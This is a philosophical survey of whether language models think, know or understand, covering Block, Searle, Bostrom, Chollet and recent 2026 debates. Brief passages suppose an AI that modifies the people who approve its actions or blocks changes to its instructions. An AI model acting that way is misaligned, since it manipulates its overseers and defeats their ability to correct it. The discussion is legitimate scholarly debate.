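Block thought a system could be intelligent without working like a person. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. They might translate every sentence into a logical language before drawing inferences from it, while we reason directly in English. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

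Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but thinks we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He compares it to a man who courts a woman with romantic lines that a friend whispers to him. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't obviously support the behavioural test, since the woman hears the same words whoever composed them. She has to learn how the man produces them to find out that he is reciting.

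The argument does not depend on consciousness. Even if the machine felt satisfaction whenever it found a matching entry, it would not be reasoning. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, whereas Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance. If beings much smarter than humans filled in the table, the machine could outperform every human in conversation without thinking.

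### How large would the table be?

Language models are sometimes said to work like Block's machine, but simple arithmetic rules this out. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and consider texts of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words. The number of possible texts is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰⁰.

Almost all of them are gibberish. If we suppose that only ten tokens would be sensible at each point, there are still

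10¹⁰⁰⁰

sensible texts. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store a whole text, storing them all would take 10⁹²⁰ universes. With ten choices per token, the number of texts equals the number of atoms after only 80 tokens, or about 60 words.

A programmer could make the table smaller, because the machine needs only one good reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge writes half of the 1,000 tokens and has ten choices for each, the table needs about 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, which is still far too many to store. This estimate also assumes that the judge types only sensible things, but the test doesn't require that.

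A real model is tiny by comparison. A trillion weights at 16 bits each hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The model's training text might be 10¹⁴ tokens long, the upper end of LeCun's estimate. That text would contain at most about 10¹⁴ passages of 1,000 tokens, or one for every 10⁹⁸⁶ sensible texts of that length. In any long conversation, the model's input is therefore almost always a sequence of words that its training text did not contain. Its weights must hold something much more compact than a list of replies, from which it computes each reply.

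Multiplication is a simple case. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have nearly 10²⁰ entries, but the method children learn at school fits on a page. Anything that reliably gives the right products without a table that size must be using some method.

A system that does more than look up answers is not necessarily thinking. A pocket calculator multiplies without a table of every product, and hardly anyone believes it thinks. Weizenbaum's program could respond to far more sentences than anyone could list, and Block considered it totally without intelligence. A language model might likewise store many short phrases and standard patterns, and combine them by rules too shallow to count as reasoning. The arithmetic rules out only the extreme case of a system that does nothing but look up complete answers. To find out what a model does instead, researchers have to test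 it on changed problems and examine its internal workings.

The arithmetic does not refute Block either. In the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), the philosopher Tim Maudlin calls the size of the table "beside the point". He argues that if an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right behaviour, intelligence does not consist in producing it. He is right about the concept of intelligence, but someone testing a real machine can safely ignore the possibility that it contains 10⁵⁰⁰ prepared replies.

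A critic who uses Block's argument against language models must show that a model's processing is relevantly like the lookup table's. Searle's argument, if it works, applies to every program, so a critic who uses it doesn't need to show how the model works.

### Searle's review of Bostrom

In October 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us by themselves are "not a real danger", because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard quotes the passage in a reply, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014).

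The review relies on a distinction between observer-independent and observer-relative features of the world. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that mountains and molecules are observer-independent because they exist whatever anyone thinks, while money and marriage are observer-relative because they depend on people's attitudes. Searle thinks that computation by a machine is also observer-relative. An extract in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) uses the sum 2 + 2 as an example. When Searle adds the numbers himself, the computation is real regardless of what anyone thinks. The electrical changes in his pocket calculator are real too, but they count as addition only because a conscious being interprets them as addition. Preston traces this to Searle's claim that syntax, the assignment of 0s and 1s that defines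 a computation, is not a physical property.

Searle said much the same about information in his reply to a letter from Floridi in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that information in a conscious mind is observer-independent, while information in books, computers and temperature gauges is derivative. This goes further than LeCun's complaint that language models have knowledge without intelligence, because if Searle is right, a computer has information only in the sense that a book does.

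His case against Bostrom can be set out as follows:

1. What happens in a computer counts as computation or information only relative to a conscious interpreter.
2. Real beliefs and desires do not depend on an interpreter, but they do require consciousness.
3. Running a program is not enough to produce consciousness.
4. So a computer has no beliefs or desires merely because of the program it runs.
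5. A superintelligence could set out on its own to destroy us only if it had real beliefs and desires.
6. So we need not fear that a computer will do so merely because of the program it runs.

The steps leading to 4 depend on whether thinking and wanting must be conscious. They allow for an artificial brain made of some other material. Searle compares it to an artificial heart, which doesn't need to contain muscle but has to pump blood, something a computer model of a heart doesn't do. An artificial brain would likewise have to produce consciousness, not just simulate it.

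Floridi objected to dividing everything into the observer-relative and the observer-independent. He pointed out that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, but is not a matter of opinion, since sand is never food. Similarly, computation might depend on how a physical system is built and used, but not on what people think of it. Floridi still agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know. He thought the pressing question was what our surroundings increasingly enable these systems to achieve.

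Hibbard disputes step 5. Searle had asked why appropriate behaviour isn't enough. He granted that nobody cares whether a computer that flies planes or plays chess is conscious, but wrote that if we fear a "maliciously motivated superintelligence", the malice has to be real, and without consciousness it cannot be. Hibbard answers that Searle has this backwards, because the danger lies in what the machines do. Self-driving cars can kill people whether or not the cars are conscious, which is why Google put great effort into making its own safe. Computers that ran the world economy would be far more dangerous. Hibbard also mentions machines that change the source of approval for their actions, for example by modifying the people who give it, and human competitors who use superintelligent machines carelessly to win.

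Hibbard is right about the danger. The electrical changes in a computer are observer-independent even by Searle's standards, and so are their effects. If they move a ship's rudder, the ship turns, whether or not anyone interprets them as a computation. Searle could easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone in sight, so he accepted that a machine can carry out a lethal plan without desires. But he found it unrealistic that a machine would do so for its own reasons. Bostrom's paperclip example falls between these cases. Somebody gives the machine a harmless goal, and it harms people because they are in the way. The example involves no malice, so it doesn't matter whether a machine can be malicious.

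Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, defends Searle by arguing that computers will have no objection if we change their instructions to keep ourselves in charge. This is true if an objection has to be felt. But a machine could block such changes without minding them, just as a chess program blocks attacks on its king. Whether such a machine would be an agent depends on what else agency requires.

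The philosopher David Chalmers had already suggested that an argument about superintelligence could avoid this dispute by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. A commenter quotes him in Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Systems with apparently superintelligent outputs, he argues, would have "a transformative impact on the rest of the world", whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. His proposal leaves open whether anyone can build such systems. A critic can still object to forecasts based on the good answers of present models if the way those models produce them cannot be extended much further.

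### Is broad and deep performance enough?

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a commentary in *Nature* that artificial general intelligence has already arrived. As quoted by Daily Nous, they start from a common definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require breadth, or ability in many fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance in each. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it lacks breadth. They don't require perfection or superintelligence.

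They also point out that we judge whether other people understand from their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads. The authors think we should judge machines the same way. Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest includes ordinary conversation, and the next includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. The authors hold that the leading language models have reached the lower two levels.

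Much of the commentary answers objections. One objection is that models do not set their own goals. The commentary replies that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked, would still be intelligent. Another is that models have no bodies, and the reply is that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. The commentary concedes that models need far more data than children do, but observes that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. It also points out that people, like models, confidently state falsehoods.

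Philosophers who discussed the commentary at Daily Nous were mostly unpersuaded. Will Conner wrote that general intelligence might well require the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the oracle example does little to show otherwise. Daniel Story noticed that the commentary defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuses critics of anthropocentric bias for mentioning tasks that need a body. His point is fair, but it concerns the word "general" more than whether the systems think.

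According to the authors, a system has a world model if it can predict how things would turn out under other conditions. Block's machine has this ability for any question that fits into an hour, yet it represents nothing beyond lists of sentences, so the criterion is too weak to define a world model. It works better as evidence of one. Nobody can build Block's table, so if a real system correctly answers a wide range of what-if questions that its makers did not foresee, something in it probably tracks how the answers depend on the circumstances.

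Maudlin doubts that good answers are such strong evidence of thinking. When people give good answers, he says, we infer that they are thinking because we assume that they produce the answers much as we do. We have no such assurance about a computer. He compares the inference to judging at a glance that the fruit in a shop was grown, which is normally safe, but not for someone who knows that many people have been making imitation fruit.

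Maudlin is right that a machine's origins are relevant evidence. But new mathematical problems can also test a model, somewhat as a suspicious shopper can test a fruit by biting into it. He goes too far when he adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, because the two sides disagree about whether language models are unintelligent. Their dispute is about how much we can infer from behaviour about the process behind it, not about consciousness, and both sides could accept that thinking is sometimes unconscious.

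A separate problem is how far good results in one area support claims about others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system can have outstanding general intelligence and still fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that a high score on an IQ test does not show broad ability. If so, critics should not make too much of a silly mistake, and the commentary's argument needs evidence from many kinds of task.

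Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the commentary's reasoning is circular. Engineers design language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so such text is little proof that the model thinks. He writes that a model that passes the bar exam behaves "as if it knows the law", and that saying it does know the law requires a further inference. He suggests that readers supply the understanding when they interpret the words.

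The charge of circularity is strong when a model's training and its test both reward sounding like a person, but much weaker when the test measures something else. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, where code "runs or doesn't run", and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The charge is also weaker for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and for many of the abilities that make people worry about superintelligence, such as breaking into computer systems.

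Salvaggio's other examples do depend on consciousness, because he thinks the machine lacks an experience or there is no one to have it. He asks how well a model would have to function to behave as if it had felt a police baton on its back, and he says that it can offer a lonely person words but not presence. Better performance would not answer these objections, but they also don't show that the machine is bad at mathematics or programming.

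## Do language models know things, or only carry what people know?

LeCun accepts that language models have an enormous amount of knowledge but denies that they think. Other critics argue that the models don't know anything either, and that someone who gets a correct answer from one is drawing on what other people know, as a reader does in a library.

### Models as cultural technologies

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as cultural technologies, tools like writing and print that pass on what people have already thought. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that a large model lets people use information that other people have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who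 rated the model's outputs during training.

The authors think a model does more than store text, and they also compare it to a market. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, so a manufacturer can respond to a shortage of copper without knowing what caused it. The summary is "lossy" because nobody can recover the details from the price. A language model likewise condenses a vast body of text and lets people do new things with it, such as turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors.

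Libraries and markets depend on people who perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in and form new goals. Farrell and colleagues say that large models do none of this. They attribute hallucinations, the fluent false statements that models produce, to the models' lack of any conception of truth and falsity, and they think more data and computing power won't turn such models into agents. But they see no reason in principle why some other artificial system could not have these abilities, since human brains have them. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, still call it a "category error" to think of large models as early versions of self-motivated agents.

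The market comparison makes the view more plausible, but it also weakens the claim that models only carry what people know. A manufacturer can learn something from the price of copper that no single person knew. A cultural technology such as a market can therefore produce new information, though hardly anyone would say that the market knows it.

The library comparison fits pretraining better than the later training on computer-checked proofs and programs, where a successful answer can be one that nobody has written before. Farrell and colleagues could reply that people chose the problems and built the checker, but a teacher also chooses problems and marks answers, and we don't conclude that the pupils only carry the teacher's knowledge.

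### How new sentences can borrow their meaning

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald examine a stronger version of the view, which they call bibliotechnism. It adds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Lederman and Mahowald first defend it and then raise a problem for it.

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because the biographer is using it to talk about him. Lederman and Mahowald call this kind of meaning basic, and stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce it. The same word in a printed copy of the biography has derivative meaning, because a chain of causes connects it to what the biographer wrote. Even if a loose page blew into a broken photocopier and the machine copied it by accident, the word on the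 copy would still refer to Shakespeare.

If bibliotechnism is true, any meaning in a language model's output must be derivative. But language models constantly write sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no original for them to copy. Lederman and Mahowald approach the difficulty through *n*-gram models, a much simpler kind of language model. An *n*-gram model counts how often words follow one another in its data, and gives each possible next word the probability

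(number of times the last *n* − 1 words occur followed by that word) / (number of times those *n* − 1 words occur).

If *n* is 1,000, the model copies text from its data, because a run of 999 words almost never has more than one continuation there. Its output has meaning for the same reason that a photocopy does. If *n* is 1, the model ignores the context and picks each word at random, weighted by how common it is. Each word still refers, since the model in effect copied it from somewhere. But if the words happened to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald think the sentence would mean nothing, like one formed by wind in sand, because it would lack what holds the words of a meaningful sentence together.

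A machine that replaces names shows how a new sentence could acquire meaning. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it swaps the name for another from its data and prints "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it is meaningful because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the original. Preserving grammar is not enough in general, since "The envelope boiled a quiet Tuesday into the ladder" is grammatical but meaningless.

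Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose that the model must be sensitive to intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language. Their rough test is to compare what the model would produce after different kinds of training. A modern language model trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produces intelligible text, but it would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish. Its sentences can therefore inherit both the meanings of their words and whatever binds those words together. Hallucinations are no objection, since a false sentence can be intelligible. It also doesn't matter that the model is trained only to predict the next token, since a photocopier reliably copies words by responding to patches of ink.

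This explains well how a machine without a mind could write something meaningful, but it doesn't show that the machine only passes on what people already know. The name-swapping machine can print that Plato was born in 1564 without anyone ever having believed it. When a model correctly multiplies two ten-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, it produces an answer nobody knew, even though people gave the digits their meaning.

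### The problem of new names

Lederman and Mahowald's objection to bibliotechnism concerns names that a model makes up. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and state facts about them without revealing who they were. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, "Marion Starlight" never refers to Robespierre in its training text, so the name can't have inherited that reference from the text.

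Much of this description would also fit Robespierre's ally Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day. If a person had written it, we could ask whom they meant. It is less clear how to settle this for a model, though researchers could ask it further questions and see whether the answers fit only one man.

Lederman and Mahowald's other example avoids this difficulty. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. They don't report testing this, but they expect models to be able to do it, given earlier results with pictures that models generate through code. The names clearly refer to the parts of the picture, which are on the screen. No earlier text can refer to those parts, because they didn't exist until the model drew them.

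A bibliotechnist could look for a human intention somewhere else in the process. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- **The people who rate outputs.** Their feedback might tie the model's words to human purposes. But models that have never had such feedback also produce apparently meaningful text, and could probably do these tasks well enough.
- **The model's creators.** A very precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended its readings to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model as a chatbot while another builds the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.
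- **The user.** The person who asks for an invented name may intend it to refer to whomever the description fits. But a process that generates random prompts could hit on the same request by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald think that the invented name would still refer.
- **The reader.** The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that a text's meaning depends on what an interpreter could come to know from it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply, but think it too generous. Suppose that a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the frog, but its croak would not be an English word.

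Appealing to the user's intention is a better reply than Lederman and Mahowald allow, because in the experiment they ran, somebody did ask for a name that would stand for a real person. The reply fails only when the prompt is random, and there a bibliotechnist can deny that the name refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a similar response, which accepts that most of a model's text is meaningful but denies that its new names refer. The drawback is that an apparently clear description of a picture would lack part of the meaning it seems to have.

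If language models have intentions, the problem disappears. On a standard theory that goes back to Saul Kripke, people introduce a name by intending to use it for a particular individual, and a model with intentions could do the same. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence, but not proof, that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

### Beliefs as the best explanation

Interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed, is the philosophical theory that best fits this suggestion. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work out.

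If we say that a friend buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she will probably stop after several cups and may buy more tomorrow. Atomic physics could in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts very little, because we have no independent way of finding out when the apple wants to fall.

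If we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A complete explanation would refer to the training text and billions of weights, and no one could use it to predict the answer. We can predict the answer much more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has general beliefs about such people. Attributing beliefs to the model can help even when it hallucinates. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

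Saying that a model has beliefs in this sense does not imply that it is conscious or especially intelligent. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, on many theories, rabbits and spiders have beliefs, and that few people fear such animals will be superintelligent.

Block's table of conversations is a difficult case for interpretationism. Treating the table as a sensible speaker is a much better way to predict its replies than searching 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, so the theory seems to imply that the table has beliefs. Interpretationists must either accept this or add a requirement about what happens inside the system. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein consider both behaviour and internal workings. They argue that language models have internal representations of the world but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

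Cappelen and Dever are more confident that ChatGPT has beliefs and goals. They reject the objections that it has no concept of truth, that its words have no connection to the world, and that it lacks the justification needed for knowledge. To the last objection, they reply that it has evidence for what it believes. They also argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, but lasts with a language model.

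Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make two objections to this contrast. Models can become less accurate over long conversations, and even a model that remained consistent might only be producing a stronger version of ELIZA's illusion. Their warning applies to anyone who relies on the impression alone. An interpretationist can use a better test by checking whether the attributed beliefs predict what the system does in new situations. The beliefs people attributed to ELIZA would have failed that test quickly, because they do not predict its mistakes, while a description of its simple rules does.

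### Instrumental knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which consists of certain abilities and is weaker than full human knowledge. A model that can summarise reports of floods, answer questions about them and continue them sensibly has instrumental knowledge in that domain. People also have worldly knowledge, as the paper calls it, which is the ordinary kind about things such as rivers and rain. Yildirim and Paul suggest that a model might recover some worldly knowledge if learning its tasks led it to represent the causes that the text describes, though they admit that this requires "a leap of faith".

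Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that crediting language models with knowledge takes three leaps, all of which end in absurdity: that a model of something could become the thing it models, that detecting statistical patterns could lead to knowledge of causes, and that language models are agents at all. A map doesn't know the way home, they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic, because the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools. They argue that a language model, too, has no tasks of its own and only performs ours.

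But being a tool does not rule out knowledge. A shepherd uses a dog as a tool, and the dog still knows where the sheep are. A model can also be the same kind of thing as what it models. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a machine that models someone doing addition may itself be adding. Goddu and colleagues therefore need a reason to think that modeling knowledge is more like modeling a storm than modeling addition.

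In their argument about causes, Goddu and colleagues say that no amount of prediction can provide "instrumental knowledge", the term psychologists normally use for what animals learn from the results of their own actions. For example, someone who repeatedly sees coloured lights on a wall turn green, yellow, then red can predict that green comes next. They don't learn from this that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would change the sequence.

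A barometer shows what is right about this. Suppose that storms come on 20% of all days, but on 80% of days when the barometer reads low. Then

P(storm | low reading) = 0.8.

Since the needle doesn't cause the weather, pushing it down by hand would leave the chance of a storm where it was:

P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.2,

where "do" means that someone sets the reading. If the needle did cause storms, this number could be 0.8. A list of readings and storms would look the same either way, so nobody could learn from the list alone what pushing the needle would do.

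But a language model's training text, unlike such a list, includes reports of what happened when people pushed barometer needles, took drugs and cut wires, and explanations of why barometers work. Most of us learned from such reports too. And when a model is trained to write programs that a computer checks, it learns from the results of its own attempts, which is much closer to how an animal learns from its actions than to watching lights on a wall. Goddu and colleagues can reply that the model isn't really acting, but then their conclusion rests on the claim that it is not an agent, and their argument about prediction adds little.

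### Two misconceptions

Some critics go further and deny that language models understand anything. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, quote David Leslie's claim that the models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how likely they are to occur together, and so lack basic capacities such as semantics. Keller and Eisenmann think that denials like this wrongly assume a simple training objective must produce simple processing. Evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Similarly, training models to predict tokens could lead to complex thought, but finding out whether it has done so requires looking inside the models.

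Keller and Eisenmann report an experiment in which Lennart Bürger and colleagues recorded the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3-8B, as it processed true and false statements. They trained a simple classifier on that activity to tell the two apart. On new statements that were plainly true or false, the classifier was right 94% of the time. This counts against the claim that such models have nothing like a distinction between truth and falsity. It doesn't show that the model uses the distinction, because a classifier can detect information that doesn't affect the model's answers. A stronger test would be to alter that activity and check whether the answers change.

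The other misconception, according to Keller and Eisenmann, is that a machine either thinks as well as a person or doesn't think at all. Some critics point to a mistake no adult would make and conclude that the model lacks the ability. In one test, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what someone who finds the bag thinks is in it. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 often failed to take account of this. He concluded that models probably cannot represent what others believe. But later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt spelled out what the change implied, such as that a person can see into a transparent bag. The model may have been able to keep track of beliefs to some extent but known too little about transparent bags.

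These points are effective against critics who argue from the training objective or from a few mistakes. Neither affects the claim that a language model is a tool and therefore the wrong kind of thing to know anything, because that claim does not depend on how well the model performs. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which better test results alone are unlikely to settle.

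### Animal and reflective knowledge

The philosopher Ernest Sosa's account of knowledge allows for something between full human knowledge and none. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and skilful if the archer shot well. It can be both and still hit the target by luck, as when one gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot apt if it is accurate because it is skilful. Similarly, an apt belief is true because the believer formed it competently, which he calls animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires a view of how one formed the belief and why that method can be trusted.

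If language models have beliefs at all, many of those beliefs could amount to what Sosa calls animal knowledge. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is right because training made it reliable about capitals. But if it makes up a birthday for an obscure poet and happens to be correct, a chance of about 1 in 365, it is right through luck rather than competence. Sosa's account therefore lets us say that a model knows some of the things it gets right but not others.

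Reflective knowledge is harder to attribute to models. They can give reasons for their answers, but those reasons may be plausible text that has little to do with how they produced the answers. A model that could reliably identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong would be closer to having reflective knowledge.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) draws a related but stricter line. Hila argues that models reliably transmit information that people have already justified, but lack reflective justification of their own. Hila thinks only reflective justification produces knowledge, so on this view a model's reliability doesn't count as knowledge, whereas Sosa would allow it to count as the animal kind. Hila's description of models would also fit much of what people know. Most people who know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old have never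 seen the evidence and rely on others who have. Hila can answer that a rational person at least checks whether the source is reliable, although people often neglect this too.

### What the critic has to choose

Critics who say that superintelligence arguments confuse knowing facts with thinking usually grant that language models know a great deal. Goddu and colleagues argue that the models know nothing, so a critic can't consistently accept their view and also say that a model knows things without thinking.

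Someone who says that models know things without thinking needs a modest account of knowledge, such as Sosa's animal knowledge. But the evidence that models have beliefs is partly evidence that they make inferences. We say that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history because, when told only that, it goes on to say that Lu reads French and holds office hours. If it infers new facts in this way, it is already doing a little of what thinking involves. The critic can still argue that these inferences are shallow, or that they fail on unfamiliar problems. But this is a claim about how much models can do with what they know, and only experiments can support it.

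Saying that models don't know anything avoids this difficulty and makes the amount they store irrelevant, since a library with ten times as many books is no closer to knowing anything. But if the machine has no knowledge, people who expect superintelligence are mistaking a tool for something that knows, rather than confusing knowledge with thinking. It is much less clear that this mistake would undermine their argument. An autopilot can avoid rocks by following a nautical chart, even though the chart doesn't know where they are. Someone who accepted that machines never know anything could still ask whether a machine might outperform people by using accurate information more effectively.

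A critic might avoid the choice by dropping the word "know" and saying only that models store information. The critic would then have to show that models do nothing more than store it, and calling them libraries does not show that.

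## Is intelligence how much a system knows or how efficiently it learns?

A pupil who passes an exam after one lesson seems brighter than a pupil who needed a year of private tuition to get the same mark. François Chollet, who thinks that language models work by memorising and interpolating, based a definition of intelligence on this judgement in 2019. Under this definition, a critic can admit that a model has both knowledge and skill and still deny that it is very intelligent.

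### Chollet's measure

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests based on Chollet's work, quotes him as defining a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. Efficiency depends on what the system started with (its priors), what it met while learning (its experience), and how far the tasks differ from those it had met before (their generalization difficulty). In simplified form,

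intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (*S* × *D*) / (*P* + *E*),

where *S* is the skill the system reaches, *D* runs from 0 for a task just like an earlier one to 1 for a task on which nothing earlier helps, *P* is prior knowledge and *E* is experience. Chollet's full version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general method can find that length, so the formula makes the idea precise without letting anyone calculate an exact score.

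Because the formula multiplies skill by *D*, a system gets no credit for tasks whose answers it already had. Block's table of conversations would score zero, however good its conversation, because it already stores a reply to every question. The formula divides by *P* and *E* because developers can "buy" skill, as ARC Prize puts it, by giving a system unlimited priors or training data, which hides how well the system generalises.

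Suppose that two systems learn a new board game and both reach a skill of 90 out of 100. One needs ten games and the other needs ten million. Let one unit of knowledge be what a single game teaches, and suppose that both systems start with 100 units and that *D* is 0.5. The quick learner scores

(90 × 0.5) / (100 + 10) ≈ 0.41,

and the slow learner scores

(90 × 0.5) / (100 + 10,000,000) ≈ 0.0000045.

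The quick learner is about 91,000 times as intelligent by this measure, although an opponent would find them equally hard to beat.

If the quick learner's developers had already trained it on ten million very similar games, its *P* would be about ten million, its score would fall to that of the slow learner, and *D* should fall too because the new game would be less new. Language models can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, but whether that counts as efficient depends on how much of their training was relevant. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, or some 290 million tokens. LeCun's upper estimate for a model's training text, 10¹⁴ tokens, is more than 300,000 times as much. But people also learn by seeing and acting, and evolution gave them priors that nobody knows how to count, so we can't tell from text alone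 how much less efficient the models are.

Inefficient learning may also matter less for a machine than for a person. Developers can copy a trained model's weights, but a person who spends thirty years learning a trade can't copy the skill into someone else's brain. If developers run a million copies of the slow learner, the ten million games it needed for training average ten per copy. Copying doesn't make the system more intelligent in Chollet's sense, but it does make the low score a poor guide to what the system might do.

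### Doing more with less

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) also connect intelligence with efficiency, but by efficiency they mainly mean economy of ideas. Engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because a simpler description leaves out the details that don't matter. Krakauer and colleagues call this coarse-graining, and think intelligent beings use such descriptions in their heads and carry them from one problem to another by analogy. Their main example is the inverse square law, by which a force or signal falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. Physicists use it for gravity, electric charge and sound.

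On this view, intelligence means doing "more with less", explaining more and more things with a modest set of ideas. A system that needs a new mechanism for each new problem does "more with more", and this is not intelligence, however much the system can do. A pocket calculator contains several clever methods for working out functions, but it can't detect that two of them are alike or adapt one to make another. A gifted mathematician is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators", and is often rather bad at arithmetic. Wiring a million calculators together would add capability, but not the ability to recognize that two problems are the same.

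They think language models have at best shown capability. In one comparison, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the largest model had learned a compact method for adding or many special-purpose tricks.

People can also reorganise what they know when someone tells them something. Krakauer and colleagues describe a study in which monkeys and humans learned two sets of associations between arbitrary symbols. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of brain activity that let them infer which set was in force. But the human subjects developed this pattern within minutes when experimenters explained the task to them. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of reorganisation in a language model. A model's behaviour does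 change at once when a user gives it an instruction, so to show that humans are different, researchers would need to compare what changes inside the model with what changes in the brain.

How efficiently a system learns does not determine how compact its ideas are. Astronomers learned slowly, recording the positions of the planets for many centuries before Newton found a law of gravity that fits on one line. A system that stores every new case after seeing it once learns fast but may never find a compact idea. So a critic who shows that language models need huge amounts of data has not shown that they end up with only a collection of facts.

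Krakauer and colleagues add that intelligence uses little energy. This seems a mistake if they mean it as part of the definition, since the same reasoning would then be less intelligent on an older, less efficient chip. They also see "little reason" to expect intelligence from models trained to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. But training on far more problems than the weights could store case by case pushes a model somewhat toward methods that work across many problems. Their distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle which side a given model falls on. It also sets no limit on capability, since they expect many of the models' abilities to exceed human ones, as calculators have long exceeded us at arithmetic.

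### Are human experts any different?

The philosopher Daniel Kilov thinks this standard would exclude most human thinking. In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), he argues that people solve most problems by searching through a large stock of learned patterns. He starts with experiments on analogy, the ability that Krakauer and colleagues value most.

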